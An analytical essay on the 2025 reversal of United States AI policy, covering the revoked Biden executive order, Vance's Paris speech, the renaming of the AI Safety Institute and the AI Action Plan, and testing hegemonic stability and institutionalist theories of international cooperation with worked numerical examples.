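# The 2025 reversal of United States AI policy as a test of hegemonic and domestic-politics theories of cooperation

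## What the United States changed in 2025 and what cooperation existed before

The United States leads in artificial intelligence (AI). Its companies build most of the strongest models, and it has far more of the computing power needed to train them than any other country. In 2023 and 2024 Joe Biden's administration used that position to promote international work on AI safety, chiefly the testing of advanced models for dangerous abilities. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's main AI order the same day. On 23 July his administration published an AI Action Plan that described a race for global dominance. The "reversal" of 2025 is the change of policy between those two dates.

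Two families of theory in political science give reasons to expect that a new president in the leading AI power would change how states cooperate on AI. According to hegemonic stability theory, cooperation depends on a leading state, or hegemon, that is able and willing to supply or enforce it, so cooperation should weaken if that state loses interest. In two-level game theory, which the political scientist Robert Putnam introduced, a government bargains with foreign governments and its own constituents at the same time, so a political change at home alters which foreign agreements are possible.

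Testing either theory requires an accurate account of what changed in 2025. What US leaders said, what the law required, and what officials worked on from day to day did not change together.

### The position in January 2025

Governments had been meeting about the risks of advanced AI for little more than a year. *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) traces these meetings from the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, through a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The United States played a large part in all three. At Bletchley it signed a declaration on AI risk with China and more than two dozen other countries, and Vice President Kamala Harris used the trip to announce an American AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing models. The United States joined a statement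 of intent in Seoul to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and it hosted the San Francisco meeting.

That last meeting, on 21 November 2024, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Its ten founding members were the testing bodies of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. The members named four areas of work: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems, common testing practices (with joint exercises where possible), shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development.

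The Network's members committed to little. Each of the four commitments in the mission statement begins with "We plan" and is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". No member promised to test a particular model, hand over a particular result, or keep an unsafe system off the market, and nothing in the Network's founding text was legally binding. The Network was also very new, having launched sixteen days after Trump won the election and sixty days before he took office. In January 2025 there was a good deal of declared intention but little shared technical work, and any measure of what the reversal destroyed has to start from that low base.

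### The order that Trump revoked

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it by signing another order. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register.

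Much of it assigned work to agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for "red-teaming", a structured attempt to find a model's flaws and dangerous behaviour. The Department of Energy had the same time to plan tools for checking whether a model's outputs could contribute to nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure had to assess each year how AI might make that infrastructure easier to attack.

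The duties on companies were narrower and applied to few of them. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department collect reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers large general-purpose models that pose a serious security risk, for instance by making biological weapons much easier for non-experts to produce. Such a company had to report its current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), how it protected them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests.

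Until the department settled on a more precise definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those as well. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Biden also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. The government would learn what the companies were building and how dangerous it looked, but the reporting rules gave it no power to forbid a release.

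The order also covered foreign policy. Biden wrote that leadership meant building safeguards and promoting them "with the rest of the world", and he directed the government to pursue safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". In 2023 that phrase almost certainly meant China.

### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of his inauguration, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The AI order is the 59th of 78 items on the list, a total the White House later confirmed in *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. It sits between an order about Covid vaccination for federal workers and one about sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump complained of diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI. Judging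 by this text alone, Biden's AI order was revoked along with his other orders, and nothing in it shows a considered judgement about AI safety or diplomacy.

Three days later, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for achieving this. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify actions that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The order does not mention allies, summits or the International Network.

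Legally, the revocation ended the president's instruction to collect safety reports, but it did not by itself undo what agencies had already done. *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, a National Law Review note by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, pointed out that many measures were already under way in government and industry, and that it was not yet clear which should stop. The lawyers were unsure even about finished regulations that drew on the order, including the Commerce Department's framework for the spread of advanced AI abroad. The AI Safety Institute continued under its old name for another four months.

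Americans also owed these duties to their own government. No foreign state had a legal claim to the reports, and revoking the order broke no agreement with another country. Other governments were affected indirectly, because they lost a partner that could require its own developers to disclose test results and had declared that it was willing to build common safeguards.

### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, during his first foreign trip in office, Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to foreign governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which France and India co-chaired. According to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, the subject of the summit two years before. He added that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

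Vance argued on economic grounds. He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry while it was still young, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*. He said success would come from building power plants and chip factories. He therefore pressed Europe not to over-regulate AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025), he promised to make the United States the "gold standard worldwide" in AI and objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

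In the speech, Vance offered to cooperate on American terms. He asked foreign partners to work with American firms (The Washington Times, 2025) and conceded that not every safety concern should "go out the window" (quoted in Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025). According to AP News' *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025), his message to other countries was that they could join, but Washington would happily go ahead without them.

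The summit ended with a joint text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). The French presidency's list of 11 February has 60 signatories: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Neither immediately explained why, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), though Britain did later. French officials said that more countries might still join, which probably explains why reported totals differ.

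The missing American signature is weak evidence that Washington left AI safety diplomacy, although commentators often read it that way. Most of the summit text is about access to AI for poorer countries, energy use, jobs, market concentration, and support for a United Nations dialogue on AI governance. Only one of the six numbered paragraphs is mainly about trust and safety, and there the signatories mostly look back to Bletchley and Seoul. France, the host, had also turned away from safety as the main theme, and Fuelle and Lang quote President Emmanuel Macron calling for "innovation and acceleration" at the summit. A government that cared a great deal about testing dangerous models could have declined to sign because it disliked the rest of the text. The refusal does show that the new administration would publicly stand apart from a broad multilateral text that China signed and that committed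 its signatories to almost nothing.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The tasks listed in the statement departed less from the institute's earlier work than his language did. CAISI was to help write voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with AI developers, and lead unclassified tests of models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour, and work with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on methods.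 It remained inside NIST, as NIST (2025) also told its advisory committee that month.

The centre's foreign role changed most. The institute had set out in San Francisco to develop common methods with its counterparts. Lutnick did not mention the International Network, and wanted CAISI to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

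Observers immediately disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. Carvao (2025) saw a deeper shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. There is evidence for both views. MacKenzie was describing the institute's work, and a biosecurity test is much the same under either name. Carvao was describing its purpose, and this reading fits the mandate better on foreign cooperation, because an agency that regards foreign regulation as a threat will want different things from a meeting with foreign regulators. Neither could show what CAISI's staff would actually do with their foreign colleagues, because the centre had barely begun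 work and the press statement described only its plans.

### The international chapter of the AI Action Plan

On 23 July, the White House released the plan that Trump had asked for in January. Its summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, lists seven headings in the chapter on diplomacy and security. Three cover export controls, and the others cover exporting American AI, countering Chinese influence in international bodies, testing frontier models (the most advanced ones) and biosecurity. The full text, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contains more about foreign governments than any other document from these six months.

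The central idea is an alliance built on trade, in which the United States would export its "full AI technology stack" (chips, models, software, applications and standards) to all countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". Federal agencies would help industry groups put together export packages, and buyers would have to meet American security requirements. The strategic reasoning is that if the United States does not meet the demand, its rivals will, and American allies will come to depend on those rivals.

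The plan also called for members of this alliance to keep technology from China. They were to adopt American export controls and not "backfill", which means selling what American firms are barred from selling. Against allies that did so anyway, the plan proposed using the Foreign Direct Product Rule, by which Washington claims control over certain goods made abroad with American technology, and secondary tariffs, which penalise a country for its dealings with a third. It favoured agreements among small groups of countries over "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* criticised the plan's tone, remarking that partners appear mostly as potential customers or as obstacles to be brought into line.

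America's AI Action Plan criticised existing international institutions but did not propose leaving them. It argued that too many efforts at the United Nations, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), the G7, the G20 and other bodies had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies. It called for American diplomats to use their seats in these bodies to argue for approaches that favour innovation and "reflect American values".

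Some of the Biden programme survived in other parts of the document. CAISI was to test frontier models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers in partnership with their developers. The Defense Department's research agency was to fund work on understanding and controlling AI systems. The document described cooperation with allies as essential to screening orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen. Its criticism of Executive Order 14110 was also milder than the rhetoric around it. The wording was that the order had "foreshadowed" an onerous regime, which implies that the order had not yet created one.

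The plan had little legal effect. Its proposals appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", and each needed an agency, and sometimes Congress or a foreign government, to carry it out. The plan is strong evidence of what the administration wanted in July 2025, but only weak evidence of how any other state responded.

### What counts as cooperation

The plan also makes it necessary to define cooperation. A workable definition is that governments cooperate when they adjust their own conduct to fit with that of others, for a result they could not get as well alone. If only joint declarations about safety counted, the reversal would have reduced cooperation almost by definition, since the United States stopped signing them. Counting every deal between countries would include a large sale of chips, and the reversal might then look like a great advance. Governments cooperate on AI in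 four main ways, each of which leaves a different kind of evidence.

- **Shared statements** are texts that governments sign together, such as the declarations from Bletchley and Paris. They are cheap to sign and cheap to refuse, so a missing signature is better evidence of a government's attitude than of its behaviour.
- **Joint technical work** is what the International Network existed for: specialists from several governments testing the same models, agreeing on methods and exchanging results. The evidence is in finished exercises and published findings, and it can accumulate while ministers are quarrelling.
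- **Common rules** are obligations that several governments apply in the same way, through a treaty or through matching national laws. Export controls qualify when allies align them, even though their purpose is to shut another country out, and even when one ally has pressed the others into it.
- **Membership of organisations** means belonging to a body and taking part in it: attending, paying, chairing, voting. A state can keep its seat in order to block things, which is close to what the Action Plan's drafters had in mind for the bodies they criticised.

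Under this definition, a chip sale is commerce, and it becomes cooperation only when the governments on either side also make commitments, such as security standards for the data centre or a promise not to re-export the chips.

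## Hegemonic stability theory: cooperation depends on a leading power

Hegemonic stability theory began as an explanation of the 1930s. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the world economy was unstable between the wars because no country took charge of it. Taking charge meant keeping one's own market open in a recession, lending in a crisis, managing exchange rates and supplying capital to poorer regions. Britain had done this in the late nineteenth century, but by the 1930s it was no longer able or willing to, and the United States was unwilling to take over. Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer" (quoted in Webb and Krasner, *Hegemonic stability theory*, 1989).

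In this account, the United States failed to lead in the 1930s more because it was unwilling than because it was unable. The case is therefore the closest precedent in the theory's literature for a leading power that loses interest in cooperation.

Kindleberger did not expect several middling countries to share the job of keeping the world economy stable, because he regarded stability as a public good, which benefits every country, including those that pay nothing towards it. A small country knows that its contribution will hardly affect the outcome, so it is tempted to leave the paying to others. If every country reasons this way, none will provide stability, even though all of them want it.

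### Olson's privileged group, with an example

The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains so much from a shared benefit that it would provide that benefit even without help from the others. Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (1989) presents hegemonic stability theory as an application of this idea, with free trade as the benefit and the leading state as the member that provides it.

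Suppose a good costs *C* and is worth a different amount, *v*, to each state. The good is worth having if the sum of the *v*'s exceeds *C*, but a state will supply it alone only if its own *v* exceeds *C*. A problem arises when the sum exceeds *C* but no single *v* does.

In an invented example, a programme of shared AI testing costs 100 and yields benefits of 200, with 120 going to the leading power and 80 to everyone else. The leader pays the full cost because it still gains 20, and the others benefit without paying. Then a new government takes office in the leading state and values the programme at 40.

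| | Old government | New government |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | 100 | 100 |
| Value to the leading power | 120 | 40 |
| Value to all other states | 80 | 80 |
| Net gain to all states together | 100 | 20 |
| Net gain to the leader if it pays alone | 20 | −60 |

The programme is still worth more to all states together (120) than it costs, but no state will now supply it alone. Even if the other states pooled everything they gain, they would be 20 short and would need the leader to contribute. A deal in which the leader paid 30 and the others 70 would leave everyone better off. Kindleberger argued that states would probably fail to reach one like it, because each would wait for someone else to pay. Snidal and Robert Keohane objected that small groups and institutions could often do better.

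A drop in the leader's valuation from 120 to 99 ends the programme just as surely as a drop to 40, because the example treats the programme as all or nothing. Governments can usually run a smaller testing programme, with fewer exercises and fewer staff, and a leader that valued the programme at a third of the old figure might well pay for one. The theory therefore gives reason to expect cooperation to shrink after the leader loses interest, but not necessarily to disappear.

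The example also measures benefits as governments see them, and a new president may see less benefit even though a dangerous model is as dangerous to Americans as before. If the programme is actually still worth 120 to Americans, ending it leaves all states together a net 100 worse off, and the table understates the loss.

A cheaper programme is also easier for another state to take over. If the programme cost only 30 and a single other state gained 35 from it, that state could fund it alone. Testing AI models costs much less than rescuing a currency, so a replacement for American money is more plausible here than in Kindleberger's history. American access to the models would be harder to replace, because most of the leading developers are American companies.

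### Gilpin and Krasner on power and open trade

The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner accepted the argument about public goods but put more weight on security. Open trade may make every country richer, but not at the same rate, and a government may refuse a deal that benefits it if a rival gains more. A dominant state has less reason to worry about rivals' gains. According to Webb and Krasner's summary, an open system raises the dominant state's income, growth and political power without much disturbing its society. Such a state also has the economic and military means "to entice or compel others" to open their markets.

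The two versions make different assumptions about what states want. In Kindleberger's version, states share an interest in stability but cannot organise themselves to provide it, whereas in Gilpin's and Krasner's, they may have no common interest, and cooperation happens because it suits the strongest state.

AI policy in 2025 looked more like the second picture, at least from Washington, where the Action Plan described a race. But rivalry with one power can make a leader generous towards others. Webb and Krasner note that during the Cold War the United States tolerated European and Japanese departures from free trade to keep those countries on its side against the Soviet Union. The same reasoning would lead an America worried about China to court its allies, for example through Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative Washington launched in December 2025 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026,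 *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

The theory's record as a forecast is mixed. In the mid-1970s Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner all warned that the United States had lost its dominant position and that the open world economy would erode. A decade and a half later, Webb and Krasner found that the American share of OECD output had fallen from 57.7 per cent in 1953 to 40.4 per cent in 1970, but had then held steady, at 39.8 per cent in 1986. World trade had kept growing faster than output.

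Defenders could reply that American power had stopped declining. Russett (1985), in *The mysterious case of vanishing hegemony; or, Is Mark Twain really dead?*, distinguished a state's resources from its control over outcomes, and thought that American control had barely declined. One reason was that much of what the United States supplied to the world had particularly benefited the United States, so it had little cause to stop. These replies keep the theory from being refuted outright, but its forecast still failed. The dispute also concerned a slow loss of American power, whereas in 2025 American policy changed within months.

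### Leaders that pay and leaders that compel

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, showed that writers on the subject had treated two kinds of leadership as one. A "benevolent" leader supplies the good because it gains enough to cover the cost, and smaller states benefit without contributing. A "coercive" leader makes the others contribute or comply. Gilpin leaned towards the coercive view. Russett reports that Gilpin argued the United States had been able to extract contributions from other states almost as a government does.

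A coercive leader would make the other states help pay for the testing programme. Under the old government, it might collect 60 from them and pay 40 itself. The other states would still gain 20 together, and the leader would gain 80 instead of 20. Under the new government, which values the programme at only 40, the leader could demand 70, pay 30 and still gain 10. A leader that can compel others may therefore sustain a programme that a benevolent leader would have dropped.

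The leading power has to want the programme, though. If its new government would rather have foreign regulators leave its companies alone, it can use the same pressure to get that. In the coercive strand of the theory, the presumption is that other states will move towards whatever the leader now prefers, which need not be safety or any other kind of cooperation. The Action Plan described some tools suited to applying this pressure, including secondary tariffs and the extension of American export rules to goods made abroad.

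### The American lead in AI

Neither strand applies unless the United States is the leading power in AI. Its lead in computing power is large. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent in the rest of the world.

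Those figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses public information on systems up to March 2025, so they describe the balance of power in the first weeks of the reversal. The researchers estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but they believe the national shares are broadly right. The shares are based on where machines are located, although a company in one country can rent a machine in another.

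The gap is even wider when measured by ownership. The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns the leading AI chips. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies owned more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. The Chinese figure is probably too low because it leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad, but Epoch doubts that smuggling comes close to closing the gap.

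This is a very dominant position by the standards of the older literature. In 1948 the United States accounted for 33.2 per cent of world trade and Britain, its nearest competitor, for 23.7 per cent. The American lead in monetary reserves was larger, at 50.1 per cent to Britain's 7.1 per cent in 1950. The five-to-one lead over China in the United Nations figures falls between these two, much closer to the lead in reserves.

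The United States has the strongest position in AI, but some measures show a smaller lead. The United Nations panel counts 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, or about 55 per cent of the total, compared with 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from everywhere else. China is therefore a serious competitor. The United States also could not supply the technology without foreign companies. ASML, a European firm, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in East Asia manufactures those chips. Each has at least 80 per cent of its market.

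The American government also does not own most of what makes the country powerful. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the computing power in their data rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Britain's government could tell its treasury to lend money in a crisis, but an American president who wants to share test results from a privately owned model needs the company's agreement or a law that compels it. In January 2025 Trump cancelled the order that had provided some of that compulsion.

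### A change of will without a loss of power

The reversal changed what the American government wanted but did not reduce its power. If anything, American companies gained ground. Epoch AI estimates that the same five firms' share of AI computing rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent in late 2025. The versions of the theory therefore lead to different expectations in this case. In most discussions of American decline they led to the same ones, because American power and willingness to lead seemed to be fading together.

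A theorist who predicts from power alone should expect no break in cooperation. Webb and Krasner call the distribution of power among states the "primary determinant" of the character of the international economy, and in AI that distribution barely changed during 2025. But this version of the theory does not easily explain the reversal in US policy. If a state's relative power determines its interests, the United States should have wanted much the same in February 2025 as in December 2024. Supporters can reasonably answer that the theory explains changes over decades, not months, but then steady cooperation through 2025 and 2026 would do little to confirm it.

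Kindleberger's version requires the leading power to be willing as well as strong, and *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* describes the "willing" use of power as a general theme among theorists of hegemony. On this view, the reversal should have reduced the supply of public goods, with less joint testing or less sharing of its results, and no other state making up the difference. If the same work continued at the same level without American support, that would be strong evidence against this version.

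If the coercive strand is right, other governments should have softened their own AI rules, adopted American export controls or accepted American standards, especially those that depend most on American chips and security guarantees. Such changes would not by themselves prove coercion, since some governments had their own reasons to change course. France, for example, had already turned its summit away from safety before Vance spoke. Evidence of specific threats or reluctant compliance would be more persuasive.

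The last two expectations can both come true, since joint safety work might shrink while other states go along with Washington on trade and export controls. Only the version of the theory that relies on power alone is incompatible with a sharp break.

The theory becomes circular if analysts infer the leader's willingness from the outcome, blaming each failure of cooperation on an unwilling leader and crediting each success to a willing one. Evidence of American will therefore has to come from somewhere other than the results. For 2025 it comes from the two January orders, Vance's speech and the Action Plan, which recorded the administration's preferences before most of the consequences could appear. They show a clear loss of interest in multilateral safety diplomacy. They are weaker evidence of a loss of interest in technical testing, which the Action Plan kept.

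### Whether AI safety is a public good

The expectation of fewer public goods applies to AI safety work only if that work is a public good. A similar dispute arose over free trade, which the political scientist John Conybeare argued in 1984 was not a public good. As Hausken and Plumper (1997) explain in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, he pointed out that a government can use tariffs or quotas to shut one country out of its market while admitting others. Countries also compete for the benefits, so one country's gain from trade can reduce another's. If countries can exclude those that do not contribute, free-riding is much less of a problem, and a single leader is less necessary.

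Gowa thought that such critics overstated their case. She granted that the theory's assumptions simplify, but argued that they capture real obstacles, such as when each state's best choice depends on what others do, or when governments have unequal information. Hausken and Plumper add that excluding a country takes monitoring and enforcement, which someone has to provide. If every member would rather leave punishing cheats to another, then enforcement is itself a public good, and the original problem recurs. This reply is sound, but its force depends on how much monitoring and enforcement exclusion takes, which varies from one good to another.

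AI safety work produces several kinds of goods, and published research and testing methods come closest to the textbook definition of a public good. Once a government institute releases a method for measuring whether a model helps with bioweapons, any other institute can use it without leaving less for others. The benefit is uneven in practice because most countries, as the United Nations panel observes, lack the expertise to assess frontier models even when they have the method.

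Results for a particular model are easy to withhold. The panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. In the United States, CAISI has early access to models through voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Tanner and colleagues. A foreign institute without its own agreement learns the results only if the company or the American government passes them on. When a few allies share this information, it is a club good, a benefit that members can deny to everyone else. Conybeare's argument fits it well, and members can exclude a country simply by not sending it the results. The American loss of interest might then lead to a smaller club, or one whose members must give something in return, without ending the exchange.

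The third benefit is lower risk, and almost no one can be excluded from it. If testing leads a developer to stop its model from helping someone build a pathogen, people in every country are safer, whether or not their governments contributed. This is the strongest case for treating AI safety as Kindleberger treated economic stability. But a leader's own precautions provide only part of this protection, and it needs developers in other countries to take precautions too. The United Nations panel notes that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have almost no ability to prevent misuse after release. If a Chinese developer releases a capable open-weight model, careful testing of American models will not prevent its misuse.

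Access to chips and computing is not a public good, because the supplier can refuse it to a customer and a chip in one data centre is not available to another. The panel warns of the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support". Washington can use its control over that supply as a threat, which it cannot do with a published testing method. The benevolent strand is therefore most plausible for open research and the reduction of shared dangers, and the coercive strand for dealings with governments that need American hardware.

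## The opposing case: cooperation can outlast the leading power's support

An international institution may survive without the support of a leading power, even if that power was crucial to building it. The political scientist Robert Keohane defended this view in *After Hegemony* (1984) against Kindleberger's conclusion that stability needs one state to provide it. Keohane thought the United States had already lost its dominance of the world economy, but he expected other governments to keep many of the arrangements it had sponsored because they would be worse off without them.

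### Why members keep an institution

Keohane started from an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose soot from a paint factory falls on a neighbouring laundry's washing. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would need $20,000 for indoor drying. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to clean up, and each gains $5,000. Coase's result requires clear legal rules, full information and bargaining that takes no time or money. But no authority above governments enforces their rights, each government knows things that the others do not, and negotiation is slow. Keohane concluded that governments build institutions because they would otherwise miss deals that benefit all of them.

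An institution makes bargaining easier because its members settle the basic rules once instead of reopening them for every new issue. Members also have a regular place to meet, often with staff, and officials who handle several related issues together can trade a concession on one for a gain on another. A government that suspects its partner of hiding something may refuse even a good deal, much as a buyer distrusts the seller of a used car. Shared rules and regular reports reduce that suspicion by making monitoring easier. Governments also have more to lose by cheating, since breaking one rule damages their standing on every other issue the institution covers.

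In joint AI testing, members have to agree on what counts as a dangerous capability, how to test for it, and who may see the results. Once they have agreed, the next exercise takes much less effort than the first. If the leading power then loses interest, the others still have the methods and contacts to carry on without starting over.

In an earlier article, *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982), Keohane complained that hegemonic stability theorists had looked at the supply of institutions but ignored the demand for them. They could not explain why institutions often change long after the distribution of power has shifted, or why some last longer than others in the same field.

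Keohane's reasoning fits an old institution with many rules better than a new one with few. The International Network was still new when Trump took office, so its members had few established rules and procedures to lose. Keohane also took governments' desire for agreements as given. He noted that American "isolationists" and "nationalists" wanted fewer agreements than "internationalists" did, and admitted that his theory could not explain the difference. The theory can therefore explain why governments that still want to cooperate continue to do so, but it gives no reason to expect them to keep wanting to after the US government stops.

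### A small group can replace the leader

Even if the remaining members want to continue cooperating, someone has to supply the public good. Snidal argued that a few states could do so together. Hegemonic stability theorists assume that states cannot organise collective action, and without that assumption a single dominant provider is one special case among several. Cooperation then depends on whether there is a *k*-group, the smallest set of states that would gain from supplying a public good even if everyone else contributed nothing.

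Suppose the leading power in the earlier example now pays nothing, and three middle powers, A, B and C, consider a reduced testing programme that costs 40 instead of 100. The programme is worth 20 to A and 16 each to B and C.

| States that pay | Value to them | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 52 | 40 | 12 |
| A and B, or A and C | 36 | 40 | −4 |
| B and C | 32 | 40 | −8 |
| A alone | 20 | 40 | −20 |

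If A pays 16 and the other two pay 12 each, all three gain 4. None of them can free-ride. If B stopped paying, A and C would have to spend 40 on something worth 36 to them, so they would stop too, and B would lose its gain of 4. The same would happen if A or C stopped paying. The leading power can free-ride, and it gets whatever benefit the reduced programme brings it without paying.

The arrangement fails if the programme costs more than 52. It also fails if the work depends on something only the leader can supply. If the testers needed unreleased American models and could not get them, the programme might be worth half as much to them, or 26 in all, which is less than its cost of 40.

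A lower cost can also encourage free-riding. At 34, A could run the programme with either B or C, so each would be tempted to let the other pay. A fourth state that valued the programme at 16 would create the same temptation at the original price, because three of the four would be enough to fund it. Governments also don't know one another's valuations this precisely, so each has a reason to understate its own.

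In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) accepted Snidal's conclusion that cooperation need not vanish when a hegemon declines, but called his defence of it "ill-founded". They proposed a different model, in which small states may gain from the decline and, more surprisingly, the hegemon may too. The testing example shows one way this could happen, since the leading power gains if others run a smaller programme that it does not pay for. The example's arithmetic does not rely on Snidal's derivation, so Hovi and Rasch's objection does not affect it.

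### Why a weaker leader gathers a broader group

Governments also choose how much to do together and whom to include. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, built a model of these choices. The largest state moves first. In each round it names a coalition and demands the same level of effort, *a*, from every member. The members then decide, simultaneously, how much to contribute. A contributor's payoff in that round is

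*Q* + *wa*ᵝ − *a*ᶜ

Here *Q* is the amount of the public good that other states supply and *w* is the contributor's own size. The exponent β lies between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of effort yields less than the last, and *c* is greater than 1, so each extra unit also costs more. No state, not even the leader, is large enough to gain by contributing alone. This assumption is harsher than Kindleberger's, since he expected a willing leader to contribute regardless of what the others did.

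In the model, states cooperate because they expect to meet again. If one contributes too little, every member stops contributing for several rounds, so the cheat saves its effort once but loses the shared good until the punishment ends. Small states have the most to gain from cheating, because a given effort is as burdensome for them as for any other state but adds little to what they enjoy. As the leader demands more, only larger states still find it worthwhile to contribute, and the coalition shrinks.

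A very large leader prefers intensive cooperation and does not much mind losing small contributors. If one of them cheats, the leader would rather continue without that state than halt the whole programme, so it cannot credibly threaten to halt it. Small states that know this will free-ride. A weaker leader needs their help more, so it asks for less and keeps more of them in the programme.

Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of state systems, holding the combined size of the other states at 2 while raising the leader's size from 0.65 to 1. Where small states were most common, the effort demanded rose from 1.80 to 2.86, while the coalition shrank from 44 to 32 per cent of the other states' combined size. In systems with fewer and larger states, effort rose from 5.04 to 7.40 and the coalition shrank from 62 to 54 per cent. Leaders above a certain size preferred to exclude non-contributors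 from the benefits when they could do so at a fixed cost.

These results depend on the rule that every member makes the same effort. With a separate quota for each country, a leader could bring everyone in. The model also compares leaders of different sizes, and the United States did not shrink in 2025, so the model applies to the reversal only if the American loss of interest left joint testing to a smaller leader, such as Britain or the European Union. In that case, the model predicts a broader group with less demanding work. Where Washington still wants to lead, as it does on chips, the same reasoning points towards small, exclusive groups.

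### Earlier American exits

Most international institutions have survived American exits. In *After Exit*, Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) collected 115 cases between 1945 and 2020 in which the United States left an institution, failed to ratify an agreement it had signed, or cut off all funding. He compared participation, commitment and regular meetings over the ten years before and after each exit, where enough time had passed, and classed an institution as decaying if any of the three declined. About 65 per cent did not decay. The share was 80 per cent for organisations and 55 per cent for agreements.

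The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty limiting the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, nearly failed after President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. It could take effect only once it was ratified by countries that had produced 55 per cent of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent, so the others could reach the threshold only with Russia, which had about 17 per cent. Russia was thus as indispensable as each middle power in the testing example, which gave it bargaining power. It ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in 2005. The treaty later lost much of its reach, as Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011 and Japan and Russia took on no targets for the period after 2012.

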